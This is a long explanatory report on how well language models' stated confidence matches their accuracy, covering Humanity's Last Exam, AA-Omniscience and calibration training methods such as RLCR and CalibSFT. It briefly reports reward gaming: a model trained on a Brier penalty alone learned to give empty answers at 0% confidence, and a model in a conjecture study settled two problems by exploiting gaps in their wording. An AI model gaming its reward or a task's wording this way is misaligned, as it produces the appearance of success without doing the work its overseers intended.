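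*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four models on six subject areas of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. In an earlier version of the paper, before the researchers corrected how answers were marked, geography ranked last for one model, so marking errors alone can change which subject looks worst.

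### Differences that have nothing to do with self-knowledge

The most obvious alternative explanation is that some subjects have harder questions. If gpt-oss had stated 90% confidence on every SuperGPQA question, its overconfidence gap would have been 13 points in mathematics and 69 in aquaculture, although it would have been equally unaware of its limits in both. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) made questions harder within a single task by narrowing the margin within which an answer counted as correct, and the models became more overconfident.

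The mix of question formats also affects calibration error, because a blind guess is more likely to be right on a multiple-choice question. If half of one subject's questions have five options and the rest are exact-match, a model that guesses every answer at 90% confidence has a gap of about 80 points between its confidence and its accuracy. If only a tenth of another subject's questions have options, the gap is about 88 points. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 144 exact-match questions among the 178 text-only physics questions in HLE, so about 19% are multiple-choice, compared with 24% of the exam as a whole.

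Some subjects also have few questions. If a model gets 40% of HLE's chemistry questions right, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 points either way, compared with 3 points for mathematics.

The exam's calibration code could distort the comparison further if, like the port described earlier, it skips the last group of 100 or more answers. Chemistry has too few questions for a second group, so its calibration error would come out as zero. In physics and biology, only the 100 least confident answers would count. Running this code on each subject separately could make mathematics look worst, even if the model were equally overconfident in all four.

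### Answer keys by subject

The quality of answer keys varies by subject, which also affects measured overconfidence. Zhai and colleagues, who checked and repaired HLE, analysed the 1,832 questions that failed their first check. The percentages below describe only those questions.

| Subject | Valid question statements (%) | Valid answers (%) | Invalid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92 | 59.6 | 36.8 |
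| Biology and medicine | over 92 | 58.6 | 38.2 |
| Chemistry | 73.3 | 67.3 | – |
| Physics | 30.0 | under 30 | – |

In mathematics and biology, reviewers could usually decide whether an official answer was right, and they found more than a third wrong. In physics, they marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as uncertain. The low share of valid physics answers therefore mostly reflects undecided cases, and the number of wrong official answers could be high or low.

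On the repaired questions, models' accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. If their confidence stayed about the same, the faulty originals had inflated measured overconfidence most in physics and biology. But the physics result is probably based on few questions, because the reviewers recorded relatively few definite defects in that subject.

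A closer review suggests that physics has faulty reference answers about as often as other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 99 exact-match physics questions that need several steps of reasoning, and found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer in 16 of them (16%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 25%). The exam's organisers estimated 15.4% for all subjects and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, so the true differences between subjects may be small.

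### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

In research mathematics, a model can be badly overconfident and still have some idea of which problems it is likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton and Rutgers with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, using problems from geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to the study of curved shapes and spaces.

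In August 2026, the researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, half of them relatively unknown and half somewhat known in the field. The model estimated its chance of settling each one, then spent until September 1 trying to prove or disprove them. It could search the literature, run calculations and work in several parallel copies.

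The researchers excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight had already been solved, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and the model had answered two by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, while its mean forecast was 61.7%.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast (%) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5 | 2 |
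| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0 | 0 |

The model's ECE was 51.3 points, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher forecast than an unsolved one. Four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% were solved, compared with five of the other 70.

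Nine successes are too few to measure discrimination precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. Five of the nine solutions also seem to use only two lines of argument between them, because some of the problems were closely related.

Unlike HLE's filter, choosing problems by the model's own forecasts would not make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. But asking for 100 problems might have. If the model could find only 30 that it gave an even chance of solving, it would have had to inflate its forecasts for the other 70. Nearly half the forecasts were just above the required minimum, which is consistent with this. But inflation can't be the whole explanation, since the model solved only 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least a 70% chance.

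A model forecasting whether it will complete a proof must account, before starting work, for the time available, the tools and the chance that a promising idea will fail. On an exam, it usually rates an answer it has already written, which is then checked against a key. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. Most of its failures were unfinished attempts rather than wrong answers, and more time might have changed some of them.

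The model's finished work was much more reliable than its forecasts. The model answered 11 of the problems that were still open, including the two with faulty wording, and all 11 answers passed a computer check in the proof language Lean. Some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. A separate copy of the model had already reviewed each solution, so the reliability comes partly from that review.

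### Do checkable steps give mathematics and physics an advantage?

Models might be better at estimating whether their answers are right in mathematics and physics than in biology and chemistry, where more questions depend on recall. A model that solves an equation can check the result by substituting it back in, and in physics it can also check the units. If it recalls which enzyme breaks down a compound, it has little to check except how familiar the answer seems.

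Solutions in physics seem easier to check. The software described in *Theoria* (2026) checks a model's solution step by step and either certifies it or declines to. On 65 GPQA Diamond questions, it certified 12 of 14 solutions in general and high-energy particle physics, but 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. One of the 34 certified answers was wrong, compared with 5 of the 31 others. This shows that a separate checker can use a solution's steps to help separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that a model's own stated confidence reflects those steps.

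*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests the idea more directly by comparing a model's confidence before and after it solves a question. Calibration generally improved after solving but changed little on factual recall, which fits the explanation. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially worse calibrated after solving logic questions, which should also have checkable steps.

ConfidenceBench offers weaker support. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all models were well calibrated on its 50 calculation questions, but those models also got most of the questions right, which left little room for overconfidence.

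The results from Yoon and colleagues count somewhat against the idea that checking steps produced the advantage in mathematics. If it did, longer reasoning should help more there than in other subjects. Averaged over the four reasoning models in the table above, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than for their counterparts without long reasoning, and the gain was about the same in mathematics as elsewhere. However, the counterparts also wrote out some steps, so both groups had something to check.

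Cacioli explains the MMLU results in nearly the opposite way, suggesting that a series of plausible steps in formal reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, while a model may have a clearer sense of whether it knows a professional fact. But Cacioli's prompt asked only for a letter and a confidence figure, so most of the models probably wrote no steps they could check. The low score for formal reasoning therefore doesn't refute the idea that steps help.

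A question's subject is also a poor guide to how easily its answer can be checked. Of the 144 exact-match physics questions mentioned above, 45 did not need several steps of physical reasoning, and some were pure recall. Organic chemistry has long chains of reasoning that are hard to verify because they depend on how real molecules behave.

A better test would label each question in all four subjects as derivation or recall, and match the two groups for accuracy, format and answer-key quality. The same model would state its confidence at three points: before solving, after giving an answer without showing steps, and after writing a full solution. If checkable steps are the cause, derivation questions should have the higher AUROC in every subject, but only after the full solution. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) took a step towards this by dividing physics, chemistry and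 biology questions into three levels of difficulty, but it used four open models that are now old.

The test would need many wrong answers from the model. With about 20 per group, Cacioli's AUROC intervals were typically 0.2 wide, and halving that width would take roughly 80 per group. For eight groups and a model that gets two-thirds of the questions right, that requires about 1,900 questions. SuperGPQA is large enough, but researchers would have to remove the answer options from the calculation questions, because a calculated result that isn't among the options reveals a mistake.

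## Have newer frontier models become better calibrated, or only more accurate?

On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), newer models have much lower calibration errors than the models tested at its launch, but mostly because they answer more questions correctly. With one clear exception, there is little sign that the leading models state much lower confidence than their predecessors. Almost no calibration figures are available for the models of autumn 2026, but a separate test of factual knowledge suggests that some of them have become much better at declining questions they would get wrong.

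### Results since launch

Two calculations help separate accuracy from confidence. Adding a model's RMS calibration error to its accuracy gives an approximate upper limit on its mean confidence. Dividing the same error by the error the model would have if it always claimed certainty shows how much better calibrated it is than that baseline, with a ratio near 1 meaning it is about as poorly calibrated.

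The accuracy and error figures below come from the *Nature* paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Han and colleagues, and Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and are not published results. The names of three leading entries are unconfirmed, so the table identifies them by their rank on 24 November 2026.

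| Model | Listed by | Accuracy (%) | RMS error | Accuracy + error | Error as % of always-certain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 20.3 | 34 | 54 | 43 |
| o4-mini (high) | April 2025 | 18.1 | 57 | 75 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 7.8 | 75 | 83 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6 | 72 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 81 | 72 |
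| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 82 | 68 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6 | 50 | 91 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 | 74 |
| First place | November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 94 | 86 |
| Second place | November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 67 | 37 |
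| Fifth place | November 2026 | 44.5 | 51 | 96 | 92 |

Scores from other testers don't show which models the three are. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports 46.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 45.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither figure matches an entry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 53% for Fable 5 in a different test of the same exam.

Differences of about a point in the table mean little, because the listed results for a single model can shift by that much. Scale AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 45.90% accuracy with a calibration error of 50 in February, and at 46.44% with an error of 51 in May.

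The top-ranked model has a calibration error of 39, less than half that of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or o1. But its accuracy and error add up to 94, compared with 92 for GPT-4o at launch. It may therefore have stated about as much confidence as GPT-4o and had a lower error because it answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 3%.

The same pattern holds across the whole leaderboard. The 22 entries with accuracy below 10% average 6% accuracy and a calibration error of 80, which add up to 86. The 14 entries with accuracy above 25% and a published error average 38% accuracy and an error of 46, which add up to 84. Accuracy is 32 points higher in the stronger group and error is 34 points lower, so lower confidence can explain very little of the difference in error.

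The sum is only a rough estimate of mean confidence, though. Han and colleagues measured mean confidences of 55% for o3 and 77% for o4-mini, 1 or 2 points above the sums in the table. The later models have no published mean confidences, so their sums can't be checked this way.

### Comparisons within model families

Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences in training and in how models respond to the prompt. Here are the changes from the launch models to the best confirmed entries of 2026:

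| Developer | Models | Accuracy (%) | RMS error | Accuracy + error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.6 → 46.4 | 88 → 51 | 93 → 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.7 → 44.3 | 89 → 38 | 92 → 82 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 → 36.2 | 84 → 47 | 88 → 83 |

The clearest case is Google's Gemini, whose calibration error fell by 37 points while its accuracy rose by 42, so the gain in accuracy more than accounts for the fall. Most of the change came after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an error of 72. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 21 points lower and its accuracy is 25 points higher. Its error is only slightly lower than it would be if the model had claimed certainty on every answer.

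For OpenAI's models, the sum fell from 91 for o1 to 54 for o3 in April 2025, then rose to 75 for GPT-5 and 82 for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro is still some way below GPT-4o and o1, so OpenAI's models have probably become somewhat less confident on this exam since its launch, though most of the drop from o1 to o3 has reversed.

GPT-5 Pro is a better comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro than GPT-5 is, because OpenAI's Pro versions use more computation on each question. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11, while their sum went from 81 to 82. These figures suggest that the newer model is right more often but about equally confident.

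Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 ten weeks apart, in February and April 2026, according to Epoch AI. The newer model was slightly more accurate and had a slightly higher calibration error, but both differences are small enough to be noise.

A model that gets more questions right should be more confident on average, so a rise in mean confidence isn't a fault in itself. Suppose a model averages 95% confidence on its right answers and 65% on its wrong ones. Its mean confidence would be 73% at GPT-5's accuracy and 78% at GPT-5.4 Pro's. Its overconfidence gap would fall from 47 points to 34 with no change in its confidence on wrong answers. The published calibration errors for the two models fell by nearly the same amount, from 50 to 38. GPT-5.4 Pro may still have become less confident in its mistakes, but these figures are no evidence that it did.

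### Was o3 better calibrated or just less confident?

o3's calibration error fell sharply, but random confidences would have given it nearly the same error on HLE, as described earlier. o3 may have learned to state lower confidence without learning which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

Han and colleagues also tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. The model got 96.7% right, but its mean confidence was only 84%, and its calibration error was 24, compared with 4 for o1. Lower confidence made o3 appear better calibrated on HLE but worse on questions it could answer.

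The two newer models, o3 and o4-mini, did adjust their confidence somewhat to difficulty, however. Between GSM8K and HLE, mean confidence fell by 7 points for o1, 22 for o4-mini and 29 for o3. All three should have fallen by much more, since accuracy dropped by more than 75 points. o4-mini was also well calibrated on GSM8K, with 99% confidence and a calibration error of 3. It may be a better example of progress than o3, despite its higher calibration error on HLE, although neither model's confidence was a good guide to which HLE answers were right.

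The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking o3 to explain its confidence score cut its calibration error on GSM8K from 24 to 9 and raised its mean confidence to 90%, even though it never wrote the explanation. Its accuracy didn't change. A difference between two generations can therefore depend partly on how each responds to a particular prompt. Han and colleagues did not test the modified prompt on HLE.

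### The entry with an error of 20

The second-placed model on the November leaderboard is the best candidate for a real improvement in calibration. By the sum in the table, its mean confidence is at most 66.5%, or about 70% allowing for omitted answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is about as accurate, but its mean confidence could be as high as 97%.

That confidence may not be useful, since a model with the same accuracy could get a calibration error of only 3.5 by stating 50% on every answer.

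Random confidence is a lower bar. If a model drew its confidence evenly from 0% to 100%, without regard to whether it was right, its expected error would be:

RMS error = √( 1/12 + (0.5 − accuracy)² )

In this formula, accuracy is a fraction, the 1/12 comes from the spread of the random numbers, and the other term comes from the distance between their average and the model's accuracy. At 46.5% accuracy, the formula gives an error of 29 points. The exam's code tends to give lower values (Han and colleagues got 36 for o3, where the formula gives 41), so the error from random numbers may be in the mid-twenties, which is worse than an error of 20.

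Among the 14 entries with accuracy above 25% and a published error, it is the only one that does. The first-placed model's calibration error of 39 and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 are both worse than random confidence would have given them. This comparison is harsh because the models' percentages may help in choosing between answers, while random numbers cannot. But it shows that most leading models are still far from stating appropriate confidence on this exam.

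The second-placed model could instead be underconfident. The same reasoning that limits its mean confidence to 66.5% gives a minimum of 26.5%, which would be 20 points below its accuracy. Underconfidence would be unusual on HLE, but it is consistent with the two published numbers.

### What accuracy and error leave out

The leaderboard's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 97% confidence on every answer and got 46% right would have a calibration error of 51 and an AUROC of 0.5. A second model might state 96% on half its answers, of which 79% are right, and 83% on the rest, of which 13% are right. It would have the same accuracy and calibration error, but an AUROC of 0.83. A chemist could make good use of the second model by distrusting any answer with a stated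 confidence below 90%.

Both of these imaginary models would look like Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the leaderboard. So Gemini's confidence could be informative despite its near-maximum error, and no less informative than that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which has a lower error.

ConfidenceBench provides some evidence that Google's newer model improved by more than its accuracy alone would explain, at least on four-option questions, although the benchmark doesn't test expert-level science. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Brier score was about what it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was clearly better than that strategy would have given it. The Gemini 2.5 models refused more of the questions, which makes the comparison less reliable.

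Even there, newer models were not always better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all 15 models, below the older 2.5 generation. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation in every family, so the effect of model size could easily be mistaken for progress over time.

Calibration also doesn't carry over from one exam to another. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of ConfidenceBench's question types, but on HLE it had 34% accuracy and a calibration error of 46, which almost certainly reflects overconfidence.

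Reasoning effort also complicates comparisons between models. ConfidenceBench found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but was 0.121 at high effort. The HLE leaderboard includes models at "high" and "xhigh" effort as well as Pro versions, so some of the differences between generations may come from longer reasoning rather than a better model.

Developers of later models also had access to the questions, so the *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately. Memorised answers improve both accuracy and calibration. Suppose a model with 30% accuracy and 90% confidence on every question learned the answers to a tenth of the questions and gave them with 100% confidence. Its accuracy would rise to 37% and its overconfidence gap would fall from 60 points to 54, but its calibration on questions it hadn't seen would be unchanged. The exam's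 organisers keep a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but the leaderboard doesn't include results on it.

The exam's question filter also favours later models in this comparison. A newer model makes only some of the same mistakes as the models used in the filter, so its calibration error would tend to be lower even if models judged their answers no differently.

A model with stricter safety filters could look less well calibrated than its predecessor only because it refuses more questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions. If a grader recorded those refusals as wrong answers with 100% confidence, they would add 9 points to the measured overconfidence gap.

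### Calibration figures for the models of autumn 2026

Developers don't appear to have published calibration errors for their autumn models. The leaderboard lists Sonnet 5.5, which it marked as new in November, with an accuracy of 46.12% at the "xhigh" setting but no calibration error. A calibration error would have been easy to interpret, because the model's accuracy is nearly the same as that of the entries with errors of 20 and 51.

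According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI changed the "hallucination rate" it gave for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publishing the model's launch post, and revised the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

The hallucination rate fell sharply between the two models under either set of figures. But it isn't a measure of calibration error, because it doesn't compare any stated probability with how often the model is right. The term also has more than one definition. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on an outside test that used a different one.

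### Willingness to guess on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis. The current version has 3,000 questions with no answer options, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences, and a model may decline to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

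hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions and either declined or gave partial answers to the rest, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In October and November 2026, leading models differed enormously:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate (%) |
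|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59 |

The figures for Claude and GPT come from Artificial Analysis' posts of late October and November. The settings aren't equivalent, so part of the difference could be due to how long each model reasoned.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 60% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model answers 62 of the questions, gets 60 right and declines the other 38, so its hallucination rate is 5%. If it states only 50% confidence in each answer, it is underconfident by 47 points.

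The rate can also rise when a model gives fewer wrong answers. If a model goes from 30 wrong answers and 30 refusals to 20 wrong answers and 10 refusals, out of 100 questions, its rate rises from 50% to 67%. This makes the rate awkward for comparing model generations, because newer models usually know more and so have fewer questions left to decline.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining it with the other published rates gives the approximate counts per 100 questions below, some of which don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

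| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as % of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |

Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 93% of the questions it answered. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% right had it answered them all, but the highest accuracy of any model on the test is 68%. It must therefore have been fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong. This is better evidence of discrimination in an autumn 2026 model than anything on the HLE leaderboard, although the test covers facts rather than hard scientific reasoning, and the model never stated its confidence as a percentage.

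Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination.

When the test launched in November 2025, the best frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even though the current version dropped questions that had become too easy.

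Gemini's history shows that a model's willingness to guess can have little to do with its stated confidence. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Yet its calibration error on HLE was almost as high as that of an always-certain model. Google had evidently made the model much more willing to decline factual questions, but this did little to correct the confidence percentages it gave after answering hard ones. This may be partly because HLE's prompt asks for an answer without offering the option to decline.

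OpenAI's models have moved in the same direction, but less consistently. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Greater knowledge can't explain this change in behaviour. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but Artificial Analysis revised the question set between the two results, so it is hard to tell whether the 8-point difference is a partial reversal.

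## Can training or later correction make the confidence reliable?

Training and later correction can both greatly lower calibration error on questions like those used for the training or correction, but much of the benefit disappears on easier, harder or unfamiliar questions. Lowering a model's average confidence has also proved easier than making that confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the only expert science exam in these experiments, training barely improved that separation.

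### Correcting the percentages afterwards

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged. A researcher asks it questions with known answers, works out how often it is right at each stated confidence, and replaces each percentage with the observed accuracy. Here are invented results for 500 practice questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 120 | 40% |
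| 80% | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

When the model next writes "95%", the user reads it as 40%. This correction lowers the ECE on the practice questions from 52 points to zero. If a model uses many different percentages, the researcher fits a curve through the results instead of correcting each percentage separately.

The correction works only if the new questions are about as hard as the practice ones. Suppose it lowers a stated confidence of 95% to 40%. On an easier exam, where 85% of the answers given at 95% confidence are right, the corrected figure is 45 points too low, while the original was only 10 points too high. On a harder exam, where 10% of those answers are right, the corrected figure is still 30 points too high.

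The difference in accuracy between real exams can be even larger. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34% on Humanity's Last Exam and 91% on GPQA. If it had stated the same confidence on every question of both exams, a correction fitted on the first would have set that confidence to 34%, which is 57 points too low for the second.

Such a curve also can't improve the ranking of answers. The 120 right answers and 180 wrong ones at 95% confidence all become 40%, so a user still can't tell them apart. As long as a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one, the order stays the same or some answers become tied. In the example, AUROC is 0.59 before and after the correction.

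A more powerful correction uses a second model that takes the question and the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Because it uses more than a confidence percentage, it can improve the ranking of answers by confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one on a small model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 37 to 7 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.66. But on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the small model got only 12% right and the second model's ECE was 64. On GPQA, the second model's ECE was 16, but its AUROC was only 0.52, barely better than chance.

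### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (p − y)²

As in the Brier score, p is the stated confidence and y is the outcome. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward simplifies to:

expected reward = q² − (p − q)²

The second term again makes the average reward highest when the model states the true probability. The first term rises with q, so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.16 when the model states 40% and −0.14 when it states 95%.

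Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues used the Brier penalty alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration error and accuracy were both zero.

A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can favor deliberately wrong answers because it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average even at the ideal confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score zero. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it does not create this incentive.

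Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains a model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The training questions came from a version of HotpotQA in which some of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | GPQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
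| None | 39.7 | 53 | 39.5 | 51 | 0.49 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 39.5 | 60 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 41.5 | 16 | 0.55 |

Training a small model with the usual reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, made its calibration on GPQA worse without changing its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) after training was 60, almost exactly what it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. This is direct evidence, though from only one model, that rewarding only correct answers can raise stated confidence.

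RLCR cut the ECE on GPQA to 16, but its AUROC was 0.55 with a margin of error of 0.05, so its confidence may be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.27, worse than the 0.24 that a model with the same accuracy would have scored by always stating 41.5%. Training on mathematics instead gave a lower ECE on GPQA, 10, but an AUROC of only 0.57.

The results on other tests suggest why calibration transfers poorly. The table sorts these tests by the difference between the trained model's accuracy on each and its accuracy on HotpotQA.

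| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1 | 3 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8 | 6 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4 | 19 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 16 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (simple mathematics) | 86.3 | 20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3 | 30 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1 | 34 | 0.60 |

ECE was low on tests where the model's accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA, and mostly grew with the gap between the two. The model was underconfident on CommonsenseQA and overconfident on SimpleQA. It had apparently learned, in part, a level of confidence that suited HotpotQA, and a fitted curve has the same weakness. But its AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the unfamiliar tests, which shows that it had also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent.

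Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 9 instead of 3. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE from 37 to 34.

In the training on factual questions described earlier, Guo and colleagues used an algebraically equivalent reward. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident (stated confidence above 70%) fell from 89% before training to 4% afterwards.

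### CalibSFT

Calibration rewards alone don't break a model's habit of stating a few high percentages because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows, training has little effect on percentages the model rarely tries. In symbols, the change in the tendency to state a particular value is:

change ∝ π × (u − J)

Here π is how often the model states that value, u is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all the values it states. Suppose the true chance of being right is 20%, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 20% in the remaining one. The push towards 20% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time.

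During training with three different calibration rewards, ECE fell from about 25 points to between 8 and 14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training before the reinforcement learning. It teaches the model to use the whole scale:

1. The model answers each practice question 50 times, and software marks the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that response (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 40%, right responses get 70% and wrong ones get 20%.
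3. The researchers select the same number of responses for each target value. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
4. The model learns to reproduce the target confidence for every selected response, but learns the reasoning and answer only from the right ones.

The targets in step 2 still average to the success rate (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%), so they separate right responses from wrong ones without biasing overall confidence.

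The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the averages.

| Training | Maths: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 34.4 | 0.72 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 14.2 | 0.80 | 46.4 | 25.5 | 0.61 |
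| RLCR only | 65.3 | 14.5 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

The combination was best on every calibration measure, in mathematics and outside it. Adding CalibSFT to four other calibration rewards also lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC. RLCR alone had a higher average AUROC than the untrained model in the final benchmark results, so the decline seen during training did not carry over to these averages.

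The benefit remained when the researchers took the most common of several answers and averaged the confidence stated with it. ECE for RLCR fell from 17.6 to 9.7 in mathematics and from 30.5 to 18.2 elsewhere. The paper calls this self-consistency, although the confidence is an average of stated percentages rather than the usual share of answers that match.

An ECE of 18 outside mathematics is still large. CalibSFT alone also made the model badly underconfident on GSM8K, where it got 95% of the questions right but its ECE rose from 3 to 31. Adding RLCR brought the ECE back down to 3.

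In a test of selective answering, the researchers used half the questions to find a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, with 95% certainty. On the mathematics benchmarks, a user could accept 31% of answers after RLCR alone and 63% after CalibSFT and RLCR, compared with 82% for a perfect ranking. On the other benchmarks, no threshold met even a looser limit of 20% errors after RLCR alone. Adding CalibSFT raised the share of accepted answers to 20%, compared with 55% for a perfect ranking.

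### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

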